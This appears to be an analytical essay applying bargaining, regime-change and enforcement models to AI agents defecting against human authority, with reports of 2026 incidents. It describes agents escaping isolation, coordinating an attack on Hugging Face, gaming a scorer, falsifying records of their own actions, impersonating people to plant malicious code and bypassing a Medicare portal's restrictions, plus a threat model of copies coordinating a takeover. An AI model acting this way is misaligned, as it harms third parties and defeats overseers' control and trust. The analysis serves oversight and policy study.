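So far, we have assumed that compliance is worth nothing to the agent. Suppose instead that it is worth v, where success is worth 1, and that the agent loses v if it defects and fails. Ignoring the option to wait, the agent then defects only if its chance of success is greater than v. An agent with a 10% chance of success would accept any arrangement worth more than 0.1, and people would probably be glad to offer one.

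In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach this kind of bargain. He points out that war is costly, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem. A rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now.

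If AI agents are growing stronger, people are in the position of the declining state. An agent with a 10% chance of success may promise to comply forever in return for 0.2, but once its chance reaches 60%, defection is worth more to it than the agreement. People who foresee this have a reason to shut the agent down early, which gives an agent that expects a shutdown a reason to act first. People's promises are weak too, since a company that has agreed to keep a model running can change its mind when a better one is ready. Fearon's other main explanation for war, that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it, also makes a bargain harder. The agent could get better terms by proving its strength, but people might then switch it off.

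In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law leaves people and AI systems with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each side could then profit from a long series of small trades and would lose future ones by attacking. In the inequality, these rights raise v. They think a bare right not to be switched off would do less, because people would gain nothing by respecting it.

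But trade may not raise v fast enough. An agent with a 90% chance of success would keep to an arrangement only if it were worth more than nine tenths of what the agent could take. Property could also improve the agent's chances, since money buys computing power and help. Contracts restrain both parties only while a court can enforce them against both, so the remedy depends on the enforcement it is supposed to protect. People could repeal the rights, and agents that expected repeal would value the rights less.

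Salib and Goldstein can reply that most people keep most contracts without a court's involvement because they want to do business again. This is plausible while agents are strong enough to be worth bargaining with but too weak to ignore a court's judgment. The rights could delay defection during that period, but they are unlikely to restrain an agent that no longer needs its trading partners.

### Many agents against one authority

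Agents that could never defeat an authority alone might do so together. An authority that can handle 30 cases a year can't stop a thousand agents that break the rules in the same week. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) analyses this kind of problem with a model that economists use for bank runs, currency crises and revolutions. The paper does not discuss AI, but the same structure applies to AI agents.

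Each agent decides whether to attack the authority. The authority falls if the share of agents that attack, A, is at least as large as the authority's strength, θ. An authority with a strength of 0.6 falls if at least 60% of the agents attack at once. Each attacker loses c, which is between 0 and 1, whether or not the attack succeeds, and gains 1 if it succeeds.

| | Authority falls (A ≥ θ) | Authority stands (A < θ) |
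|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks | 1 − c | −c |
| Agent does not attack | 0 | 0 |

An agent expects to gain from attacking only if it thinks the probability that the authority will fall is greater than c. If every agent knows that the authority's strength is 0.6, they could all attack because each expects the others to, or all hold back because each expects the others to hold back. A bank run works the same way, since depositors who would have left their money in a sound bank withdraw it if they expect everyone else to.

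In the main version of the model, nobody knows the exact strength. The agents start with a shared belief about it, and each then receives a private signal equal to the true strength plus random error. Agents with low enough signals attack. Only one outcome is possible if the signals are accurate enough compared with the shared belief. The exact condition is β ≥ α²/(2π), where α is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the shared belief and β is the precision of the signals.

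As the signals become almost perfect, the threshold for the authority's strength approaches 1 − c. An agent whose signal puts it exactly on the border between attacking and holding back has almost no idea whether most other agents received lower or higher signals, so it considers every share of attackers from 0 to 1 equally likely. It therefore expects an authority of strength θ to fall with probability 1 − θ. The agent is indifferent when that probability equals the cost c, which gives θ = 1 − c.

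When the cost of attacking is 0.3, authorities with a strength below 0.7 fall and stronger ones survive. Penalties that raise the cost to 0.6 lower the threshold to 0.4, so an authority with a strength of 0.5 would survive. At a cost of 0.3, almost no agent attacks an authority with a strength of 0.71, but almost all attack one with a strength of 0.69. An authority could therefore weaken a little every year with no visible effect, then lose control all at once.

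### Why surviving an attack is not the same as being safe

Angeletos and colleagues then let the agents attack repeatedly and receive new private signals over time. If the first attack fails, every agent learns that the authority was too strong for that attack to overcome, and even agents with very low signals must raise their estimates of the authority's strength. From then on, no agent wants to attack unless it expects others to join, so it is always possible that no one attacks.

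The authority may still be weak during this calm. Suppose the cost is 0.3 and the first attack would have brought down any authority weaker than 0.5. The authority that survived could have a strength of 0.55, well below the threshold of 0.7. As new signals arrive, agents rely more on them and less on the failed attack, until another attack becomes possible. Survival is more reassuring if the agents initially thought the authority was weak, because the first attack was then large, and an authority that withstood it may never face another. If they thought it was strong, only a few attacked, so its survival is little evidence of strength.

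The same authority can therefore go through periods in which no attack is possible and periods in which one could come at any time, without any change in its strength. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that the fundamentals, here the authority's strength, may predict its eventual fate but not the timing or number of attacks. If the agents initially thought the authority was strong, and its strength is above the threshold, it survives in every equilibrium the paper considers, however many attacks it faces. A weaker authority can fall, but the model does not predict when, and calm remains possible.

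The periods of calm last longer when agents learn slowly. AI agents may learn fast, since they can test a control many times a day and share the results. Public news can also end a calm period, and a sudden drop in the authority's strength can make an attack inevitable. *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, adds that agents who can observe the size of a failed attack may be able to attack again immediately. An authority can hold off an attack by raising its cost, but the cost required may rise as agents learn more, so this may only postpone the crisis.

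### Do copies of one model fit the game?

Speculators and depositors are separate people with their own sources of information. But AI agents often run on the same few models, and copies of one model have identical trained parameters. The game allows for identical reasoning, because in its solution every agent follows the same rule. Agents act differently only because their signals differ.

If copies pool their signals until all of them know the authority's strength, the game again has two possible outcomes, in which either everyone attacks or nobody does. The copies could then bring down an authority with a strength between 1 − c and 1. That authority would be safe from agents with private signals, because each of them would doubt that enough others will join.

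Copies may also be better at settling on the same outcome. A copy can reason that the others are in the same situation and will reach the same conclusion, so if it attacks, they will too. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence of what others will choose. But copies that do so act like a single player, which gains from attacking whenever it controls enough agents to win. With a cost of 0.6, agents with accurate private signals can only bring down an authority weaker than 0.4, while a model that runs 70% of the agents in a market could bring down one with a strength of 0.7.

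Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of defecting on any given day, and the authority falls if 60 of them defect on the same day. If they decide independently, this will practically never happen. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all 100 will defect together on about one day in ten, even though the average is still ten defections a day.

Similarity also helps defenders. A test that reveals when one copy defects also shows when the others would, and a developer can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. Copies also share their mistakes, so they may all overestimate their chances and attack too early. In practice, copies differ more than in the theoretical model, because they receive different instructions, see different parts of the world and generate their answers with some randomness. Finding out how closely real copies coordinate requires testing them.

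### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far comes from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them six days' access in total at its offices.

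OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on its cyber test. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents got round their isolation by exchanging messages through an internal system, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

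The agents coordinated well, although nobody had set them up as a team. They divided the work, and some became coordinators. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They developed rules for holding or vetoing actions, and later signed messages cryptographically because one agent had accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Coordination sometimes failed, as when one agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

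On July 11, after an agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked, the share of agents on the message board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. This resembles the jump in the regime-change game after public news, but the cause was probably different. The agents had no authority to overthrow, and none of them had to worry about attacking alone. They seem to have joined because others had shared a method that worked. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The 90% figure covers only agents that had found the board and stayed on it, not all the copies OpenAI had started.

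The copies showed signs of reasoning alike. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes on the board within a few hours, and agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. But the copies did not all make the same choices. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, even though it had discovered the way into Hugging Face.

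Many agents also took risks for the group. The regime-change game leaves out this behavior because each player cares only about its own payoff. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test result so that the others could learn from them. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents that had almost used up their computing budget, and pressured agents that believed they had already disqualified themselves. Targeting these agents fits the timing condition, since an agent that is about to stop running, or has nothing left to win, gains little by waiting.

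The agents also shared a false belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task in the test, and OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, a check OpenAI had not included. They spent days trying to get around the check they imagined, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Copies that misjudge a control in the same way can therefore do a great deal of damage, even when they think the control is stricter than it is.

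### Why it was not a bid for power

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. The categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. In his own summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of the cheating.

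OpenAI's technical report likewise calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the test, and the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes those actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. OpenAI has an interest in a harmless explanation, but the agents' behaviour supports this one. In a treacherous turn, an agent with a long-term goal would deliberately behave well until it judged that defecting was likely to succeed. These agents were trying to pass a test and attacked as soon as they found a method. They often wrote openly in their reasoning that they were outside the scope of their task.

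The agents did try to hide things, but mainly from automated checks. At least 7% of the transcripts contain false records of the agents' own actions, and all the cases the investigators found were small trials. Reasoning about how to deceive people was rare and weak. It is more worrying for enforcement that a search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only between three and six that considered it. An authority cannot count on some agents to report the others, especially if they are copies of one model.

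The investigation's limits affect how much can be concluded from it. OpenAI excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. It could also redact non-public information, although the investigators stand by their findings. They could not run the main model themselves, and they had so much material that they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that this method would fail if the models were working together against people. They are right about the method, but this does not show that the models were doing so. The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, but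 a poor guide to what they would do with more power.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A warning shot is a visible failure, small enough to survive, that shows a larger one is possible. The timing condition suggests one reason this one might be the last. The July agents had a modest goal and at most days to run, so they had little reason to wait. Agents with more time and a longer-term goal would have more reason to do so.

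### Nine days

The agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and the attack ended on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on July 19 and concluded on July 20, nine days after the first intrusion, that its agents were probably responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack. The agents had left an enormous written record, but nobody at OpenAI had connected it to Hugging Face.

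Measured from July 11, this was a sudden break, because the attack was over before OpenAI responded. But the agents had been leaving one another messages since May. An internal team noticed the messages and unauthorised internet access around May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It shut that system down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents found another way out the next day.

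OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were. The company had at least three opportunities to act in the six weeks before the attack, so its loss of control was gradual. Hugging Face had far less time. It cut the agents off about two days after they got in, a week before OpenAI told it whose they were.

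## Do unpunished violations add up until the rules stop binding?

Enforcement can also fail without a jump in capability or a coordinated attack. An authority has a limited number of investigators, so each new violation lowers the chance that any particular one is punished. That makes breaking the rule more attractive, which leads to more violations. Kleiman (2005) describes how common offences can overwhelm an enforcement system in this way in *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime policy funded by the US Department of Justice.

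### Two people and one penalty

Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates the effect with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for violating it is $15. Both care only about money, and the authority can punish one violation per round. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of paying $15, so each expects to pay $7.50.

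| | Bob complies | Bob violates |
|---|---|---|
| Al complies | Al $10, Bob $10 | Al $10, Bob $15 |
| Al violates | Al $15, Bob $10 | Al $7.50, Bob $7.50 |

Al chooses first, and Bob sees his choice. If Al complies, Bob complies too, because complying costs $10 and a lone violator pays $15. If Al violates, Bob also violates, because his expected penalty is then only $7.50. Al can work this out in advance, so he violates, and every round ends with two violations and one penalty.

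If the authority could punish two violations per round, both men would face a certain $15 penalty for violating, so they would comply and it would never have to punish anyone. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) conclude more generally in *The dynamics of deterrence* that a higher chance of punishment can reduce how much an authority punishes, because it can tip a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance.

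The order of moves matters in this example. If Al and Bob had to choose at the same time, it would be stable under the same rule and authority for both to comply or for both to violate the rule, since in either case neither man would gain by changing his choice alone.

### The tipping point

The example extends to any number of actors. Let V be the number of violations in a period, k the authority's enforcement capacity, F the penalty and c the cost of complying. If the authority picks its cases at random and V is larger than k, a violator pays the penalty with probability k/V and so expects to pay kF/V. Violating is cheaper than complying when

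V > kF/c

For Al and Bob, kF/c is 1.5, so it takes two violations for violating to be safe. Now suppose 1,000 firms face the same $10 cost and $15 penalty, and the authority can punish 100 violations per period. These figures, like the others in this model, are only illustrative.

| Violations | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of violating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 83% | $12.50 | Comply |
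| 150 | 67% | $10.00 | No difference |
| 200 | 50% | $7.50 | Violate |
| 1,000 | 10% | $1.50 | Violate |

The tipping point is 150 violations. Below it, violators save money by returning to compliance, so the number of violations falls towards zero. Above it, firms that had complied save money by breaking the rules too, so the number rises towards 1,000.

Restoring compliance is much harder than keeping it. Once all 1,000 firms violate, an authority that picks cases at random needs a capacity above about 667 (1,000 ÷ 1.5) to make compliance cheaper than violation again. It would need this capacity only temporarily, since 100 is enough to maintain compliance once violations have fallen. It could instead keep its capacity at 100 and raise the penalty above $100, but Kleiman argues that swift and certain penalties deter people better than severe ones, because many offenders are impulsive or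 badly informed. Acting early takes less capacity, since 134 would be enough with 200 violators. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) reaches a similar result for smuggled cigarettes, where enforcement has more effect before the illegal market has grown.

The number of penalties is therefore a poor measure of an authority's success. The authority in the example punishes 100 firms every period when 1,000 are violating and it has lost control of the market, but none when every firm complies. A low number of penalties is a bad sign only if violations are common.

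The analysis so far assumes that the authority knows about every violation. If it detects only a share d of them, a violator's expected penalty is at most dF, however many staff the authority has. With a $15 penalty and a $10 cost of compliance, violating costs less than complying whenever d is below two thirds, even for a market's only violator. Hiring more investigators to handle reported cases would not change that.

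### Why AI agents strain the model

AI agents can commit many violations without many people deciding to break a rule. In a market of 1,000 firms, at least 151 would normally have to violate the rule to cross the tipping point. But a single company can run thousands of agents, and OpenAI started tens of thousands on the cyber test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. One faulty instruction could push a market past the tipping point in an afternoon, before any other principals had compared their costs.

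The principal pays the $15, not the agent, and the principal's real choice is usually how much to spend on supervision and testing. This helps the authority, because one case can cover many violations. If ten principals are behind 1,000 violations, ten successful cases could stop all of them, as long as the authority can trace the agents to their principals and the principals can correct the agents. If it cannot trace the agents, it faces 1,000 separate investigations.

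Deterrence also depends on how likely people think punishment is, which may differ from the actual likelihood (Tyler, 2025, *Perceptual Deterrence*). Principals may therefore keep obeying a rule after the authority has stopped enforcing it, until enough of them notice. For the same reason, an authority that starts enforcing a neglected rule may see no improvement in compliance until it has publicised a few cases.

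### Breaches during tests

Several incidents in 2026 show what happened to principals whose agents broke the rules. In July, the principal was the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

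Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

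AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real. The incident is therefore weak evidence about agents in ordinary use, but it is informative about detection. The actions began on July 25, and AISI noticed on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the test itself and is now building some.

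GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions had violated its terms of service and helped remove what the agents had left. AISI tightened its controls and asked METR for an independent review. AISI's report mentions no penalty for anyone, and it is hard to see who would have imposed one, since AISI was the body responsible and had detected, stopped and published the violations itself. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the day AISI published its findings.

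AI companies made similar disclosures about their own tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes Anthropic's July 30 announcement that three of its models had breached real organisations during cyber tests. A configuration error had given live internet access to test environments that Anthropic believed were isolated. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the incidents dated back to April, so some stayed out of public view for about three months. Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May, according to a Ukrainian news report on the OpenAI breach in Australia. Published accounts record no fine or prosecution over the Anthropic and Google breaches up to early December 2026.

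### The Medicare case

The breach in Australia is the best documented of these incidents because the victim was a government that later explained what it had done. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its capabilities. A statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent got round the restrictions, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

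OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, during a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the access, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. OpenAI had known about the breach for the last 30 of those days. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

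The government's own systems had detected nothing. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promises the investigation will examine why. In the model's terms, d was zero until the principal chose to report itself, which it had no duty to do. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that disclosing such incidents was at their own discretion. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them.

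No penalty followed. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the federal police as saying they had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation. The government, as the victim, could have made that report. HeadTopics gives a different reason, that the agent had broken no current law. No court has tested this view, and Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked him about it. Enforcement therefore failed either because no rule covered the act, which would take a new statute to fix, or because nobody opened a case, which would only have required someone to file a report.

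In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans a new regulator, compulsory incident reporting within a fixed time and possibly a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. It intends to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027. This is a sharp change from December 2025, when it abandoned its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI (Mondaq, *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*). But Albanese had announced national AI standards in July, two months before he learned of the Medicare breach, so something else first changed his mind.

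The review also recommends that agencies shut down or isolate systems that do not need to be online. This is sensible, but if governments and companies take useful services offline too, the number of breaches by agents may fall without any improvement in enforcement. Kleiman gives the example of a city that closes its parks at midnight to prevent muggings. Few muggings then happen in the parks at night, but only because the public no longer goes there.

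### Has the feedback begun?

The incidents of 2026 show that principals could expect little or no legal penalty for what their agents did. Kleiman's spiral requires this, but it also requires some principals to take fewer precautions because others went unpunished. There is no direct evidence that any did, so the incidents do not show that the spiral has started.

The rising number of disclosures could reflect more violations, better detection, or both. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October, Anthropic's models tried to gain access to government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. But companies were also looking harder for violations by then. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was searching old records, so part of the increase comes from better detection.

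Violations also lose companies money and damage their reputations, even when no authority acts. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that OpenAI delayed its newest model in late September because of safety concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some of their work over the summer. These losses count towards F in the model. They are largest for well-known companies with cautious customers, and would do much less to deter an unknown operator.

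### What the authorities did with their powers

The European Union has the most extensive AI law, and its AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine the providers of general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that the providers' duties had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. It therefore could not fine anyone for the attack on Hugging Face when OpenAI announced it in July. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

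The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq to August 29. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways*, is a lawyer for such providers, and August 29 was a Saturday. One set of requests, about model safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Some of these companies may not have been in breach, because the law gives older models more time.

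Soares reports that the Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The requests about training data alone therefore involve almost one company per member of the compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point.

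Meanwhile, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's most demanding parts. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for high-risk AI systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. Companies can't violate a duty that has been postponed, so the delay won't appear in a list of unpunished violations. But they learn from it that a deadline can move, and those that prepared on time have spent money that their competitors saved. The same package of amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026, so the EU can evidently legislate quickly when enough of its members agree.

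The United States has relied on existing law and voluntary promises. On September 29, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to set up safety systems against major risks such as cyberattacks. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes the pledge as voluntary and says the meeting produced no movement towards new regulation. The administration holds that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can use existing laws.

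The FTC's investigation of the AI companies became public the next day, although the agency had begun it before the attack on Hugging Face came to light (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before, claiming it had violated consumer protection laws. The FTC had already sent OpenAI a 20-page letter in 2023 about its data and security practices, and in 2024 it examined the company's partnership with Microsoft as part of a wider competition inquiry. When the new investigation became public, the agency did not say whether it had found any violations.

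The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argues that AI systems are tools and that companies should answer for them. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. By this reasoning, it is easy to assign responsibility when a company orders a violation. But nobody told OpenAI's agent to break into the Medicare portal. To hold OpenAI responsible, an authority would have to show that the company had been careless or had misled its customers, which takes much longer to prove than an order.

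Companies' own promises were the weakest of these restraints. In February 2026, as Semafor reported at the time, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company's reasoning resembles Al's, because a developer that expects its rivals to press ahead also expects to fall behind if it holds back. Nobody could penalise Anthropic for the change, since it had made the rule itself. But it did pause some risky training that summer, though no general pledge required it to.

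### The case for cooperation

Few penalties may also be a sign of good regulation. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) argues that regulators can often achieve more by working with firms than by punishing every breach. A cooperative inspector overlooks trivial violations and gives firms time to correct serious ones. In return, firms share what they know and sometimes do more than the law requires. Tyler likewise considers other approaches cheaper than deterrence and at least as powerful.

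Scholz illustrates the choice with figures based loosely on two pollution cases in California. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on a change in production that reduced emissions more than the legally required equipment would have. In the other, the two sides fought in court for years.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons less pollution; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons less; firm pays $4 million |
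| Firm evades | 50 tons less; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons less; firm pays $3 million |

The agency and the firm both do better by cooperating than by fighting in court, because cooperation removes a third more pollution at two thirds of the cost. But each has a reason to betray the other. If the agency is flexible, the firm saves $1 million by evading. If the firm complies in good faith, the agency can remove another 25 tons by insisting on the legally required equipment as well. In a single encounter, each would expect the other to betray it, and they would end up in court.

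Repeated encounters can change this. Suppose a firm that evades once faces strict enforcement in every later round, and let w be the probability of another round. Cooperating costs the firm 2/(1 − w) million dollars in total, while evading costs 1 + 3w/(1 − w), so cooperation is cheaper when w is greater than one half. Scholz concludes that the agency must retaliate against evasion and forgive firms that return to compliance, and that firms must care about future encounters.

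Even a cooperative regulator therefore needs a credible threat. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who helped run US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would never obey, and the other 75% would obey as long as the authority convincingly threatened the 5%. This is an official's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the capacity model well. Among 1,000 firms, 50 would always violate. With the same $10 cost and $15 penalty as before, a capacity of 40 puts the tipping point at 60 violations. The 50 violators stay below it, so the other firms comply. A capacity of 30 lowers the tipping point to 45, so the 750 conditional firms start to violate as well. The authority would then need a capacity above 533 to make them comply again.

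Cooperation also helps authorities find out about violations involving AI agents, since they learned of most of the 2026 incidents from the companies involved. Harsher penalties could discourage such reports. If the authority detects 80% of violations and the penalty is $15, a violator expects to pay $12 and is better off complying. Doubling the penalty to $30 would backfire if companies stopped reporting and detection fell to 30%, because the expected penalty would drop to $9. Australia's planned law is likely to give companies that report incidents promptly some protection from penalties.

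This kind of regulation suits the leading AI developers because there are few of them, they deal with the same authorities year after year, and they have reputations to lose. It suits an anonymous operator of open-source agents much less, because the operator can vanish after one violation, which makes w close to zero. Even with a large developer, the regulator needs a way to detect evasion without the firm's help. Some American workplace safety inspectors told researchers that firms with good records had deceived them once inspections became casual.

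### Early enforcement or a habit of leniency?

The record may only show that enforcement has just begun. The AI Office had held its powers for four months by early December, and investigators rarely finish a complex case that quickly. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the Office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year, as European regulators did under earlier data protection and cybersecurity laws. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine. The Commission has also shown that it will punish large American firms under other laws. In July it fined Google €890 million over competition in digital markets, despite President Donald Trump's threats of retaliation.

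On the opposite reading, authorities have got used to letting violations pass. Australia gave up mandatory rules and then had no clear law to apply when an agent entered a government system. The EU postponed duties shortly before they were due to apply, and the US government accepted promises that it cannot enforce. Each decision had its own reasons, and none shows that officials intended to be lenient, but a company deciding how much to spend on supervising its agents sees only the pattern.

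The evidence so far favours the first reading for the EU, where formal requests followed within weeks of the new powers. The evidence is more mixed in the United States, where the subpoenas and the states' lawsuit are real enforcement steps but most new commitments for advanced AI are voluntary. Australia's police opened no case, although the government is now writing the law the country lacked.

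Until the first penalties arrive, principals have the same incentive whether the authority is still preparing or has no intention of acting, because the expected penalty for a violation is low either way. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the EU's powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The sixth month ends on February 2, 2027. The companies that ignored the AI Office's informal talks are a test of Scholz's advice. The Office tried cooperation and then sent them formal requests, so any that still do not answer should be the first to face a penalty.

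## Does delegation to AI agents weaken the people who must enforce?

An authority with too few investigators can give some of their work to AI agents. It might then handle many times more cases, and if it doesn't delegate, it may fall further behind the companies it polices. But officials can correct the agents' mistakes only if they have the skill, time and information to notice them. If delegation reduces these, people could lose control of enforcement even as the number of penalties rises.

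Delegation can weaken the people who must enforce without anyone deciding to hand over authority. An organisation gives a task to agents because they are cheaper or better at it. The people who used to do the task now review the results, so they get less practice, less time for each case and less first-hand information. Eventually they approve almost everything. The agents are then in effect making the decisions, even if the law still requires a person to make them.

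### A safety inspectorate hands over its work

Suppose a workplace safety inspectorate employs 50 inspectors, who each work 1,600 hours a year. An investigation takes 80 hours, so together they can complete 1,000 a year. The inspectorate receives far more complaints than that and starts using an agent to pick the most urgent ones.

At this stage, inspectors can still overrule the agent. They do not normally see the complaints it ranks low, but they could investigate a random sample of 100. That would take a tenth of their time and show roughly how often the agent misses a serious hazard.

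The agent does well, so the inspectorate lets it investigate too. The agent requests records, questions witnesses online and writes a case file with a recommendation. The inspectorate now completes 40,000 cases a year, which leaves an inspector two hours to review each file. Two hours is enough to spot a contradiction, but not to discover that the agent failed to question an important witness. Someone would have to investigate the case again to find that out. Reinvestigating just one case in a hundred would take 32,000 hours a year, or 40% of the inspectors' time.

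A review team loses its skills more slowly than it runs out of time. The first reviewers have all run investigations and know what tends to go wrong. If 10% of them leave each year, fewer than half remain after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and their replacements have only read the agent's files.

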